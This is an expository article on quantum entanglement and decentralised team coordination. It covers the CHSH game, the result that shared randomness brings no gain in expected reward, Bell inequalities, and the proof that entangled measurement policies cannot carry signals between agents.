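# Can shared quantum entanglement let decentralised agents coordinate better than shared randomness?

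## Agents that cannot talk, and the quantum states they can share

Decentralised coordination is the problem of getting several agents to act well together when each knows something different and none can tell the others what it knows. The agents can still agree on a plan in advance, and each can take a copy of the same list of random numbers, so that they can vary the plan from one occasion to the next and still all follow the same version. They can also share several physical systems (two particles of light, say) in an entangled state, which is a joint state that cannot be described as a separate state for each system, or as a random choice among such separate states. Each agent later measures its own system and acts on the result. The question is whether a team can do better this way than with the random numbers.

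In some tasks, shared entanglement lets agents who cannot communicate coordinate better than shared randomness does, by a provable margin. The standard example is the CHSH (Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt) game, in which two players each receive one bit and answer with one bit. According to Natur and Pereg's *Quantum Coordination and Nonlocal Games* (2026), players with unlimited shared randomness win at most 75% of the time, while players who share an entangled state can win about 85%. Such a task has a "quantum advantage", a term that more often refers to faster computation but here means that the best expected reward with entanglement is strictly higher than the best with shared randomness. In *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022), Deshpande and Kulkarni studied a family of two-agent estimation problems and found that entanglement helps only when the agents' observations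 are informative enough, and that the benefit vanishes once one agent is much better informed than the other.

Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, proved that no variables two particles carry from a common source can reproduce everything quantum mechanics predicts about them. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions. A related question arose separately in team theory, the part of control theory that studies agents with a common goal and different information. Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, gave a counterexample to the natural conjecture that shared randomness can produce every joint behaviour in which no agent's action depends on what another agent has observed.

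### Two routers, and the general problem

Ferreira da Silva and Wehner (2026), in *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems*, study a task that shows the difficulty. Two routers each receive a customer's job at the same moment and must send it to one of two servers. Each router knows how long its own job will take but nothing about the other job, and messages between them would arrive too late to help. If both jobs go to the same server, one customer has to wait for the other, which does the most harm when both jobs are long. But splitting every pair is wasteful, because a server without customers works on a background task, and in this model the benefit to that task grows more than proportionally with the server's uninterrupted time. For any given share of pairs to be split, the best rule is to split those with the greatest weight, which increases with both the sum and the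 product of the two job lengths.

To simplify, suppose that jobs are either short or long, and that only a pair of long jobs is worth splitting. The routers should then pick different servers when both jobs are long and the same server in the other three cases. When a router has a short job, the choices should always match, but when it has a long job, whether they should match depends on the other router's job, which it cannot see. The routers could be set in advance to send every job to the left-hand server, which is right in three of the four cases, and it is not obvious what other rule would do better.

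The problem with servers and customers is an example of a static team problem. In Deshpande and Kulkarni's formulation, a state of nature $s$ is drawn from a known distribution. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which depends on $s$ but not on the other agents' actions, and then chooses an action $a_i$. All agents share one cost or, with the sign reversed, one reward $r(s,a)$, where $a$ is the list of all their actions. They may talk freely before the observations arrive, but not afterwards.

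What the team does, taken as a whole, is a joint policy $\pi(a \mid o)$: the probability of every combination of actions $a$ given every combination of observations $o$. Its expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,\,o,\,a} P(s,o)\; r(s,a)\; \pi(a \mid o).$$

The team controls only the joint policy $\pi$. Shared randomness and entanglement therefore differ in which joint policies they make available, and the question is whether any of the policies that entanglement adds achieve a higher expected reward. The value of a task for a class of policies is the highest expected reward that policies in the class can achieve or approach arbitrarily closely. The relevant classes, from narrowest to broadest, are policies that use only private randomness, policies that use shared randomness, policies that use shared entanglement, and all policies that carry no message between agents.

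A nonlocal game is a team problem that lasts one round and ends in a common win or a common loss. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of questions and a rule $V(a \mid o)$, which equals 1 if the answers $a$ are correct for the questions $o$ and 0 if they are not. First the players agree on a strategy and take their parts of whatever they are going to share. A referee then draws the questions from $\mu$ and hands each player its own question only. The players answer without communicating, and the referee applies the rule. They win with probability

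$$\sum_{o,\,a} \mu(o)\, V(a \mid o)\, \pi(a \mid o).$$

The simplified routing task is a game of this kind if a win means splitting two long jobs or keeping any other pair together. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner use the term more broadly and let the payoff be any real number. They need this broader definition because a wrong decision about two long jobs makes customers wait far longer than a wrong decision about two short ones.

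Many teams act more than once, and what they do now affects what they face later. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. Each agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the current state and on the team's previous actions, and all agents act at once. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the team earns a common reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. An agent can base its action on its whole history of observations and actions, so a joint policy now has the form $\pi(a \mid h)$, with one history per agent in $h$. The team tries to maximise

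$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$ only the first step matters, and the problem is once more a static one.

Other versions replace the discounted sum with the average reward over a long run, as Anantharam (2025) does in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*. Dec-POMDPs are hard even without quantum resources. A single controller can track the probability of each state and act on those probabilities. With two agents, Anantharam explains, Alice needs beliefs about both the state and what Bob believes, and Bob needs the same about her, so each must also form beliefs about the other's beliefs about beliefs, and so on. No broadly applicable method handles this regress.

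### One qubit and its measurements

To see what an entangled state adds, one needs a description of quantum states and of what happens when somebody measures them. An ordinary coin introduces both ideas in a simpler setting. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, represents a fair coin that has been flipped but is still covered as a column of two probabilities, $\tfrac12$ for heads and $\tfrac12$ for tails. If somebody uncovers the coin and sees tails, the column becomes 0 and 1 because the observer's knowledge has changed, although the coin has not.

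The quantum counterpart of a two-valued system such as a coin or a bit is the qubit. In place of a column of probabilities, its state is a density matrix $\rho$. This is a square matrix of complex numbers, two by two for a qubit, that meets two conditions. It is positive semidefinite, which means that it equals its own conjugate transpose and has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries sum to 1. (The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace, written $\mathrm{tr}$.) The covered coin fits into this scheme if its two probabilities go on the diagonal and zeros go everywhere else. What quantum theory adds is the possibility of other numbers off the diagonal. Compare

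$$\rho_{\text{coin}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_{+} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $|0\rangle$ is the column vector with entries 1 and 0, and $|1\rangle$ is the column vector with entries 0 and 1. The matrix $\rho_{\text{coin}}$ describes a qubit that is in state $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, with probability one half each. The matrix $\rho_+$ is a pure state because it is the product of a single vector, $v = (|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, with its own conjugate transpose.

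A measurement is a procedure that somebody carries out on a system and that ends in one of $m$ outcomes. Its general mathematical description is a positive operator-valued measure, or POVM: a list of positive semidefinite matrices $M_1, \dots, M_m$, one per outcome, that sum to the identity matrix $I$. The Born rule, a basic postulate of quantum theory, then fixes the probabilities:

$$P(\text{outcome } j) = \mathrm{tr}(\rho M_j).$$

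The conditions on a POVM ensure that these numbers are probabilities. Each number is nonnegative because the matrices are positive semidefinite, and the numbers sum to $\mathrm{tr}(\rho) = 1$ because the matrices sum to $I$. Most examples use projective measurements, the special case in which the matrices are mutually orthogonal projections.

Two projective measurements on a qubit are enough for now. The first, in the standard basis, has outcomes 0 and 1. The second, in what one may call the diagonal basis, has outcomes $+$ and $-$. Their matrices are

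$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\pm} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \pm\tfrac12 \\ \pm\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Measuring in the standard basis cannot distinguish $\rho_{\text{coin}}$ from $\rho_+$, because both give 0 and 1 equally often. In the diagonal basis, $\rho_{\text{coin}}$ still gives each outcome half the time, while $\rho_+$ always gives $+$, since $\mathrm{tr}(\rho_+ P_+) = 1$. The off-diagonal entries therefore affect the outcome probabilities in the diagonal basis but not in the standard basis.

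Measuring a qubit generally changes its state, unlike uncovering a coin. A measurement in the standard basis that gives outcome 0 leaves the qubit in state $|0\rangle$, whatever its state was before. An agent therefore has to choose which measurement to make, because it cannot go back to the original state and try another.

### Two qubits and the Bell state

Suppose Alice holds one qubit and Bob another. The two qubits form a joint system of dimension $2 \times 2 = 4$, with basis vectors $|00\rangle$, $|01\rangle$, $|10\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$ (Alice's digit comes first), and its density matrices are four by four. If the qubits are independent, in states $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, the joint state is the tensor product $\rho_A \otimes \rho_B$, which is formed by replacing each entry of $\rho_A$ with that entry times the matrix $\rho_B$.

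A joint state is separable if it is a product of this kind or a mixture of such products,

$$\rho = \sum_l q_l\; \rho_A^{(l)} \otimes \rho_B^{(l)},$$

with probabilities $q_l$. Every joint state that has no such form is entangled.

For ordinary probabilities the distinction would be idle, as Anantharam points out, because every joint distribution $p(x,y)$ is a mixture of products. One picks a pair $(x,y)$ with probability $p(x,y)$ and then gives Alice $x$ and Bob $y$ for certain. Density matrices are different. The usual example is the Bell state, which comes from the vector $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and has the density matrix

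$$\rho_{\text{Bell}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(There are four Bell states in all. This is the one that people usually mean when they speak of "the" Bell state.)

Anantharam proves by contradiction that the Bell state is entangled. Suppose it were a mixture of products. Every density matrix is itself a mixture of pure states, so we can take each product in the mixture to consist of a vector $\alpha_0|0\rangle + \alpha_1|1\rangle$ for Alice and a vector $\beta_0|0\rangle + \beta_1|1\rangle$ for Bob. The second diagonal entry of the mixture is the average of $|\alpha_0|^2|\beta_1|^2$. In the Bell state this entry is 0, and an average of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. So in every product either $\alpha_0$ or $\beta_1$ is 0. The top right entry of the mixture is the average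 of $\alpha_0 \alpha_1^* \beta_0 \beta_1^*$ (the star marks complex conjugation). Each of these terms contains both $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_1^*$, so the average must be 0. But the top right entry of the Bell state is $\tfrac12$, so the Bell state cannot be a mixture of products.

If two agents each write down the result of the same fair coin flip, their shared state is an equal mixture of $|00\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$. This state is separable, and its matrix has the diagonal $\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12$ and zeros everywhere else. The Bell state's matrix differs only in the top-right and bottom-left corners, where its entries are nonzero.

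### Equal random bits, and why they are not enough

When Alice measures her qubit with matrices $M_a$ and Bob measures his with matrices $N_b$, the Born rule gives

$$p(a,b) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho\, (M_a \otimes N_b)\big).$$

Let them share the Bell state and both measure in the standard basis. The matrix $P_0 \otimes P_0$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else, so $p(0,0)$ is the first diagonal entry of $\rho_{\text{Bell}}$. The other three probabilities are the remaining diagonal entries:

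$$p(0,0) = \tfrac12, \qquad p(0,1) = 0, \qquad p(1,0) = 0, \qquad p(1,1) = \tfrac12.$$

Each agent gets a fair random bit, and the two bits always agree, even if Alice and Bob are a hundred kilometres apart. Two people who each carried a note of the same earlier coin flip would get the same result. This is because the calculation used only the diagonal of the matrix, which is identical for the Bell state and the shared coin.

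What if both measure in the diagonal basis? The corners now matter. With the Bell state the two outcomes again agree every time, while the matrix for the shared coin gives all four combinations with probability $\tfrac14$. This looks like an advantage at last, and it is not one. The agents can simply share two coin flips instead of one, and consult the first when they would have measured in the standard basis and the second when they would have measured in the diagonal basis. The trick works even when Alice uses one basis and Bob the other. The results of the two flips are then unrelated, and the Bell state too gives each combination with probability $\tfrac14$. (In all these cases Alice's outcome, taken alone, is a fair coin whichever basis Bob has picked, so he cannot use his choice to send her anything.)

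More generally, fixed measurements give agents no advantage over shared randomness. If each agent performs the same measurement whatever it has observed, the outcomes follow a single joint distribution, so somebody could sample from that distribution in advance and give each agent its outcome. Gardiner and colleagues treat the outcomes as advice on which the agents act, and shared randomness allows exactly those policies in which the distribution of the advice does not depend on the observations. Any quantum advantage must therefore come from agents that each choose among several measurements based on their own observation. Even then, some sets of measurements give no advantage, as the two coins show.

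Bell made much the same point about his own example, a pair of particles whose spins always come out opposite when the two detectors point the same way. He observed that shared variables can easily reproduce this, as well as the lack of correlation when the detectors are at right angles. But at angles in between, such as 45 degrees, a simple shared-variable model in his paper gives opposite results 75% of the time, while quantum mechanics gives them about 85% of the time. Bell proved that no shared-variable model can match the quantum prediction at every angle, or even come arbitrarily close to it.

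## Shared-randomness policies

The simplest thing a team can do is to fix a rule for each agent in advance. Agent $i$ then has a function $f_i$ that assigns an action to every observation it might receive. If $f$ stands for the whole list of these functions, the joint policy is

$$d_f(a \mid o) = \prod_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = f_i(o_i)],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is a deterministic policy. An agent with $|O_i|$ possible observations and $|A_i|$ possible actions has $|A_i|^{|O_i|}$ functions to choose from, so the number of deterministic policies is

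$$\prod_i |A_i|^{|O_i|}.$$

For two agents with two observations and two actions each, that makes $4 \times 4 = 16$. A router in the simplified routing task, for example, can always choose the left-hand server, always choose the right-hand one, send short jobs left and long jobs right, or do the reverse. There are many more functions from pairs of observations to pairs of actions ($4^4 = 256$), but the other 240 require at least one router to react to a job it cannot see. (Gardiner and colleagues print a formula that gives 256 here, because it counts all of these functions.)

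Agents can also act at random. If each has only its own private source of randomness, the result is a factorised policy,

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i).$$

If all of them also see a random variable $w$, which takes each value with probability $q(w)$ whatever the observations are, the result is a shared-randomness policy,

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_w q(w) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, w).$$

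The second class is larger. With a shared coin, two routers can both go left half the time and both go right the other half. They cannot do this with private coins, because routers that randomise independently between left and right will sometimes go different ways.

### Every shared-randomness policy is a mixture of fixed rules

The definition allows randomness both in $w$ and in each agent's own choice, but the second is redundant. Suppose that agent $i$, given $w$, responds to observation $o_i$ with action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, w)$. The agent can instead make its random choices before the observation arrives, by drawing an action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i, w)$ for every possible observation $o_i$ and storing the results in a table. When the observation arrives, the agent takes the action listed for it. Because the agent reads only one entry, its action has the same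 distribution as before.

A completed table is a function $f_i$. If every agent prepares one, the list of tables $f$ comes up with probability

$$q(f) = \sum_w q(w) \prod_i \prod_{o'_i} \pi_i\big(f_i(o'_i) \mid o'_i, w\big),$$

where the last product runs over all of agent $i$'s possible observations. Adding up the lists that produce action $a$ on observation $o$ gives back the original policy:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_f q(f)\, d_f(a \mid o).$$

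Conversely, any mixture of this form is a shared-randomness policy, because the agents can use $f$ as their shared variable. Arthur Fine noted the equivalence in 1982, according to the review *Bell nonlocality* (2013).

The shared-randomness policies form the convex hull of the deterministic ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, this hull is a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon, with the deterministic policies as its corners. The agents therefore gain nothing from having more shared randomness than they need to pick one deterministic policy from a finite list. For the two routers, that list has 16 entries, even if $w$ is a real number with infinitely many digits.

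### No gain in expected reward

Shared randomness enlarges the set of policies, but it never raises the best expected reward. Deshpande and Kulkarni state this as a theorem, and the proof is short once the mixture is in hand. The expected reward $J(\pi)$ is linear in $\pi$, so

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,o,a} P(s,o)\, r(s,a) \sum_f q(f)\, d_f(a \mid o) = \sum_f q(f)\, J(d_f) \le \max_f J(d_f).$$

The middle step swaps the order of the sums. The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number averaged.

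A team that picks its rule at random from a shared list can do at least as well by working out each rule's expected reward beforehand and always using the best one. Private randomness is no better, because a factorised policy is a shared-randomness policy in which $w$ never varies. The classical value of a task is therefore the highest expected reward among finitely many deterministic rules. The routers have 16 such rules, and none is right in more than three of the four cases, which is the 75% limit of the CHSH game.

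The proof needs the weights $q(f)$ to be the same for every state $s$ and every combination of observations $o$. If they vary with $s$ or $o$, the sum no longer splits into the expected rewards of separate rules, and the conclusion fails. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2014) gives a minimal example. Nature goes left or right with equal probability, and the team has to choose the same direction without seeing nature's move. Any strategy succeeds half the time. If the team can also see a coin that lands heads exactly when nature goes left, it can succeed every time, because the coin reveals nature's move.

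Control theorists call a shared variable passive if it is independent of the observations and active if it is not. An active variable can remove the difficulty of decentralised coordination, because a mediator who sees all the observations could draw a joint action from any joint policy and announce it as $w$, and each agent would then read off its own part. Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, regard even confidential contact with such a mediator as a breach of the rule against communication. Random numbers that the routers stored last week are passive. The day's traffic reports are active if traffic also affects how long the jobs are, and they must then be counted among each router's observations.

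### When shared randomness does help

The no-gain result applies when a team maximises one expected reward and its agents can use any rule based on what they have observed. If either condition does not hold, randomness can help.

Take first a limit on an average. Two agents each decide whether to run a machine. They earn 1 if both machines run and nothing otherwise, but on average no more than one machine may be running. A deterministic policy can run only one machine, so it earns 0. With private coins the agents run their machines with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, and the expected reward $p_1 p_2$ is at most $\tfrac14$. With a shared coin they can run both machines half the time, which earns $\tfrac12$. The limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners that are not deterministic policies, and the best policy may sit at one of these. (Routers that must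 split a fixed share of their pairs face a limit of the same kind.)

*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) studies such limits for teams that act over many time steps. When agents randomise separately, the set of achievable outcomes need not be convex, so the usual method of adding a weighted penalty for each limit to the objective can fail. Randomly choosing a whole joint policy at the start makes the set convex. The paper also extends the table argument to this setting by showing that mixtures of randomised policies and mixtures of deterministic ones can produce the same probabilities for all histories and actions.

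Shared randomness also helps a team against an adversary. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) considers $k$ teammates who each choose one of $m$ actions and earn 1 if they all match an opponent's action. The opponent knows their strategy but not their random draws. A fixed rule earns nothing, because the opponent avoids the action it picks. If the teammates share a random draw, they can all pick the same action, chosen uniformly at random from the $m$, and win with probability $1/m$. If they draw separately, the best win probability they can guarantee is $1/m^k$. With three teammates and ten actions, that is one win in ten with a shared draw and one in a thousand with separate draws.

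The no-gain proof does not apply here because the team cares about its expected reward against the opponent's worst action. That is the minimum of several expected rewards, and a mixture can have a higher minimum than any of the policies in it. Basilico and colleagues show that in games without negative payoffs, shared randomness multiplies the guaranteed reward by at most $m^{k-1}$, which is the factor in the matching game. Without shared randomness, one teammate can still keep its own action frequencies from the best correlated plan, while each of the others chooses evenly among the actions it uses in that plan. Any joint action that had probability $p$ in the plan then has probability at least $p/m^{k-1}$.

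The last exception concerns agents with limited memory and goes back to an example Isbell published in 1957. In Brandenburger and La Mura's version, two people must carry out two steps of a task in order, but neither knows whether the other has already acted. The team earns 4 if the first person does step one and the second does step two, 1 if both do step one, and 0 if the first person does step two. Since neither can tell whether they are going first or second, a fixed rule has to prescribe the same step in both positions, and the best such rule earns 1.

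Now give each person a separate fair coin, with heads for step one and tails for step two. The expected reward rises to

$$\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 1 = \tfrac54.$$

A coin that lands heads two thirds of the time does slightly better, at $\tfrac43$. If the coins always land on opposite sides, the team earns 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2. Yet a single coin that both people see is useless on its own, because it sends both to the same step. The opposite coins let the two people take different roles, which the example otherwise rules out. Brandenburger and La Mura prove that classical signals never help when no course of events takes the team through two situations it cannot tell apart.

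Memory limits also matter in Dec-POMDPs, where designers often give each agent a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed number of internal memory states. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) contains an example with two hidden states and two agents that cannot tell them apart. The team gains $R$ if both agents take the action that suits the current state and loses $R$ otherwise. If the agents have no memory and choose their actions by flipping separate fair coins, the team loses $R/2$ per step on average, and biasing the coins cannot improve the result from both starting states. If they share one fair coin, their average reward is zero.

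But if the agents know the starting state, they can do even better without randomness. With two memory states each, they can alternate between the two actions in step and gain $R$ every time. The paper proves that, for a known starting state, larger controllers without a shared random source can always match smaller ones with it, so shared randomness here saves memory. It leaves open how much larger the controllers must be.

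### Bell inequalities

The no-gain result also gives a test for policies that lie beyond the reach of shared randomness. Choose any task with one expected reward, and every shared-randomness policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le \max_f J(d_f).$$

This is a linear inequality in the probabilities $\pi(a \mid o)$. If some other joint policy violates it, it is a Bell inequality.

For two agents with two observations and two actions, let $E_{xy}$ be the probability that their actions agree minus the probability that they differ, when the first agent observes $x$ and the second observes $y$. The CHSH inequality is

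$$E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11} \le 2.$$

It is enough to check this at the 16 corners of the polytope, which are the deterministic policies, because a linear expression's value at an average of points cannot exceed its largest value at those points. Eight of these policies give 2, and the other eight give $-2$.

A polytope can be specified by its facets as well as by its corners. Facets are the flat pieces of the boundary that have one dimension fewer than the polytope itself, like the six faces of a cube. Each facet corresponds to a linear inequality. Some of these inequalities are trivial because they only require a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ to be nonnegative, and *Lifting Bell inequalities* proves that such conditions are facets for any number of agents. The remaining ones are the strongest Bell inequalities, in the sense that all other Bell inequalities follow from the facet inequalities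 taken together.

For the two routers, the polytope has eight dimensions. Four are each router's probability of going left for each type of job, and the other four are the probabilities that both go left for each pair of jobs. The polytope has 16 trivial facets and eight given by versions of the CHSH inequality, which differ only in which term has the opposite sign from the other three and in the overall sign. So if neither router's choice reveals anything about the other's job, shared randomness could have produced their behaviour if and only if it satisfies all eight inequalities.

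Larger cases quickly become unmanageable. With three observations per agent there is one further type of inequality, but with ten there are at least 44,368,793, according to a count quoted in *Bell nonlocality*. Computing the facets of a polytope from its corners is hard in general, and researchers are still working on methods for it, as in *Bell Inequalities from Polyhedral Sampling* (2026).

One can test a single policy $\pi$ without the whole list by looking for nonnegative weights $q(f)$ that sum to 1 and satisfy $\sum_f q(f)\, d_f = \pi$. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve, although the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of observations. If such weights exist, the agents can carry out $\pi$ by using shared randomness to pick $f$ with probability $q(f)$. If not, a companion program (the dual) produces a Bell inequality that $\pi$ violates, whose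 coefficients can serve as the rewards of a task. A joint policy is therefore impossible with shared randomness exactly when there is some team task in which it earns more than every deterministic policy.

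## Policies made from an entangled state and local measurements

An agent that holds part of a shared quantum state can use a policy that assigns a measurement to each observation, rather than an action as a deterministic policy does. The outcome of the measurement then decides the action.

Let agent $i$ hold a system of dimension $d_i$, and let $\rho$ be the joint density matrix of all $n$ systems. For each history $h_i$ (in a one-round task, simply the observation $o_i$) the agent has a POVM with one matrix $M_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for each action. The Born rule then gives the joint policy

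$$\pi(a \mid h) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho\; M_1(a_1 \mid h_1) \otimes \cdots \otimes M_n(a_n \mid h_n)\big).$$

Any joint policy of this form is an entangled policy. The dimensions must be finite but can be as large as the agents like. The state $\rho$ is the same for all histories, and each agent's measurement depends only on its own history. (The name is slightly loose, because the definition also allows states that are not entangled.)

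### One round in order

In Deshpande and Kulkarni's description, the agents prepare the joint state before the round, each takes its own system away, and they agree on which measurement goes with which observation. Each agent then receives its observation, measures its own system with the corresponding POVM, and takes the action with the same label as the outcome.

The agents have to share the state in advance because they cannot create entanglement between distant systems without communicating. A measurement changes the state, so a team that acts repeatedly needs a fresh copy for every step. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that each agent could store its parts of many copies in a quantum memory. If messages between the agents are possible but too slow, entangled photons could instead arrive continuously through optical fibre.

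One of Deshpande and Kulkarni's estimation problems provides a numerical example of a round. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two agents independently observes it correctly with probability $\tfrac45$. Each agent then chooses action 0 or 1. The team's estimate of the hidden bit is 0 if the actions agree and 1 if they differ. A correct estimate earns 1 when the hidden bit is 0 and 3 when it is 1. In the best deterministic policy, one agent plays the bit it observed and the other always plays 0, which earns 1.6 on average.

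Now let the agents share the Bell state. Each chooses an angle $\theta$ and makes the projective measurement that assigns action 0 to the matrix

$$P(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta & \cos\theta\sin\theta \\ \cos\theta\sin\theta & \sin^2\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

and action 1 to $I - P(\theta)$. If the two angles are $\theta$ and $\varphi$, the Born rule gives agreement with probability $\cos^2(\theta - \varphi)$. The first agent uses 0° when it observes 0 and −30° when it observes 1, while the second uses 30° and 60°.

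| Observations | Difference between angles | Probability that actions agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30° | 3/4 |
| 0 and 1 | 60° | 1/4 |
| 1 and 0 | 60° | 1/4 |
| 1 and 1 | 90° | 0 |

In the order of the table, the four pairs of observations contribute 0.255, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.96 to the expected reward, which comes to 1.615. This is only about 1% above 1.6, but no shared-randomness policy can earn more than 1.6, so the joint policy in the table lies outside that class. (Deshpande and Kulkarni use complex-valued measurements, and as printed, the phases for one agent have the wrong sign. The angles above reproduce the probabilities they report.)

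### Why the agents cannot send messages this way

In the table, whether the actions agree depends on both observations. This might suggest that one agent could learn something about the other's observation from its own outcome. To see that it cannot, take two agents and add up the probabilities of everything the second might do:

$$\sum_{a_2} \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid h_1, h_2) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\rho\; M_1(a_1 \mid h_1) \otimes \sum_{a_2} M_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\Big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho\; M_1(a_1 \mid h_1) \otimes I\big).$$

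The matrices of a POVM sum to the identity whichever POVM the second agent has chosen, so $h_2$ does not appear on the right. The same argument works for groups of agents. Summing over all the actions of one group replaces each of its measurements with an identity matrix, and the result depends only on the other agents' histories. Every entangled policy is therefore non-signalling.

The right-hand side depends on $\rho$ only through the first agent's reduced state, the density matrix that describes its system alone. For the Bell state, this is half the identity matrix, so every measurement of the kind used above gives each of its two outcomes with probability $1/2$. The information is entirely in how the two agents' outcomes compare, and neither agent can compare them without hearing from the other.

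It doesn't matter who measures first, either. Suppose the second agent measures first and obtains $a_2$ with probability $p(a_2)$. Given that outcome, the first agent's system is in a new state, in which outcome $a_1$ has probability $\mathrm{tr}(\rho\, M_1 \otimes M_2)/p(a_2)$. Multiplying by $p(a_2)$ gives the original formula, and the calculation in the other order gives the same result. The agents therefore don't have to measure at the same moment, as long as each system stays undisturbed until its agent measures it.

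This proof never uses the requirement that $\rho$ has no negative eigenvalues. *Unified Framework for Correlations in Terms of Local Quantum Observables* (2009) proves that, without this requirement, the formula can produce every non-signalling policy from local quantum measurements and a matrix that has trace 1 and equals its own conjugate transpose. If the matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, it is a density matrix and the policy is an entangled policy.

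### Shared randomness as a special case

Every shared-randomness policy is also an entangled policy. Let $|w\rangle\langle w|$ be the matrix with a 1 in the diagonal position for $w$ and zeros everywhere else. Given a shared variable $w$ with probabilities $q(w)$ and local rules $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, w)$, take

$$\rho = \sum_w q(w)\, |w\rangle\langle w| \otimes \cdots \otimes |w\rangle\langle w|, \qquad M_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \sum_w \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, w)\, |w\rangle\langle w|.$$

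The state is a set of identical written notes, one for each agent. Each measurement amounts to reading the note and then acting on the local rule. In the trace, only terms with the same $w$ for every agent survive, which leaves

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big(\rho \bigotimes_i M_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big) = \sum_w q(w) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, w).$$

Deshpande and Kulkarni (2023), in *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma*, reach the same conclusion by another route. An agent can carry out a deterministic policy with a POVM that assigns the identity matrix to the prescribed action and zero to every other action, which makes the outcome certain whatever the state. The remaining shared-randomness policies are mixtures of deterministic ones, and the class of entangled policies contains all mixtures of its members.

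The converse holds for separable states. If $\rho = \sum_l q_l\, \rho_1^{(l)} \otimes \cdots \otimes \rho_n^{(l)}$, the trace of each product splits into a product of traces, and

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_l q_l \prod_i \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho_i^{(l)} M_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big).$$

This is a shared-randomness policy with $l$ as the shared variable. A team therefore needs an entangled state to produce a policy that shared randomness cannot, although some entangled states never help, whatever the agents measure. Any violation of a Bell inequality by agents that cannot communicate is also evidence of entanglement, and *Bell nonlocality* notes that this inference requires no knowledge of how the measuring devices work.

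### Mixtures and the size of the systems

To mix two entangled policies, the agents can attach a label to the state. Suppose they want to use state $\rho$ and measurements $M_i$ with probability $t$, and state $\rho'$ and measurements $M'_i$ otherwise. They share

$$t\; |0\cdots0\rangle\langle0\cdots0| \otimes \rho \;+\; (1-t)\; |1\cdots1\rangle\langle1\cdots1| \otimes \rho',$$

where each agent holds one digit of the label along with its part of $\rho$ or $\rho'$. Agent $i$ reads its digit and makes the matching measurement, so its combined POVM is $|0\rangle\langle0| \otimes M_i + |1\rangle\langle1| \otimes M'_i$. The result is the desired mixture, which proves that the class is convex (though it need not contain all of its limits).

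*Identifying Nonconvexity in the Sets of Limited-Dimension Quantum Correlations* (2015) explains that this construction multiplies the dimension of each agent's system by $|\lambda|$, the number of values the shared variable can take. If the dimension is fixed and the agents have no separate source of shared randomness, the set of policies they can carry out may not be convex.

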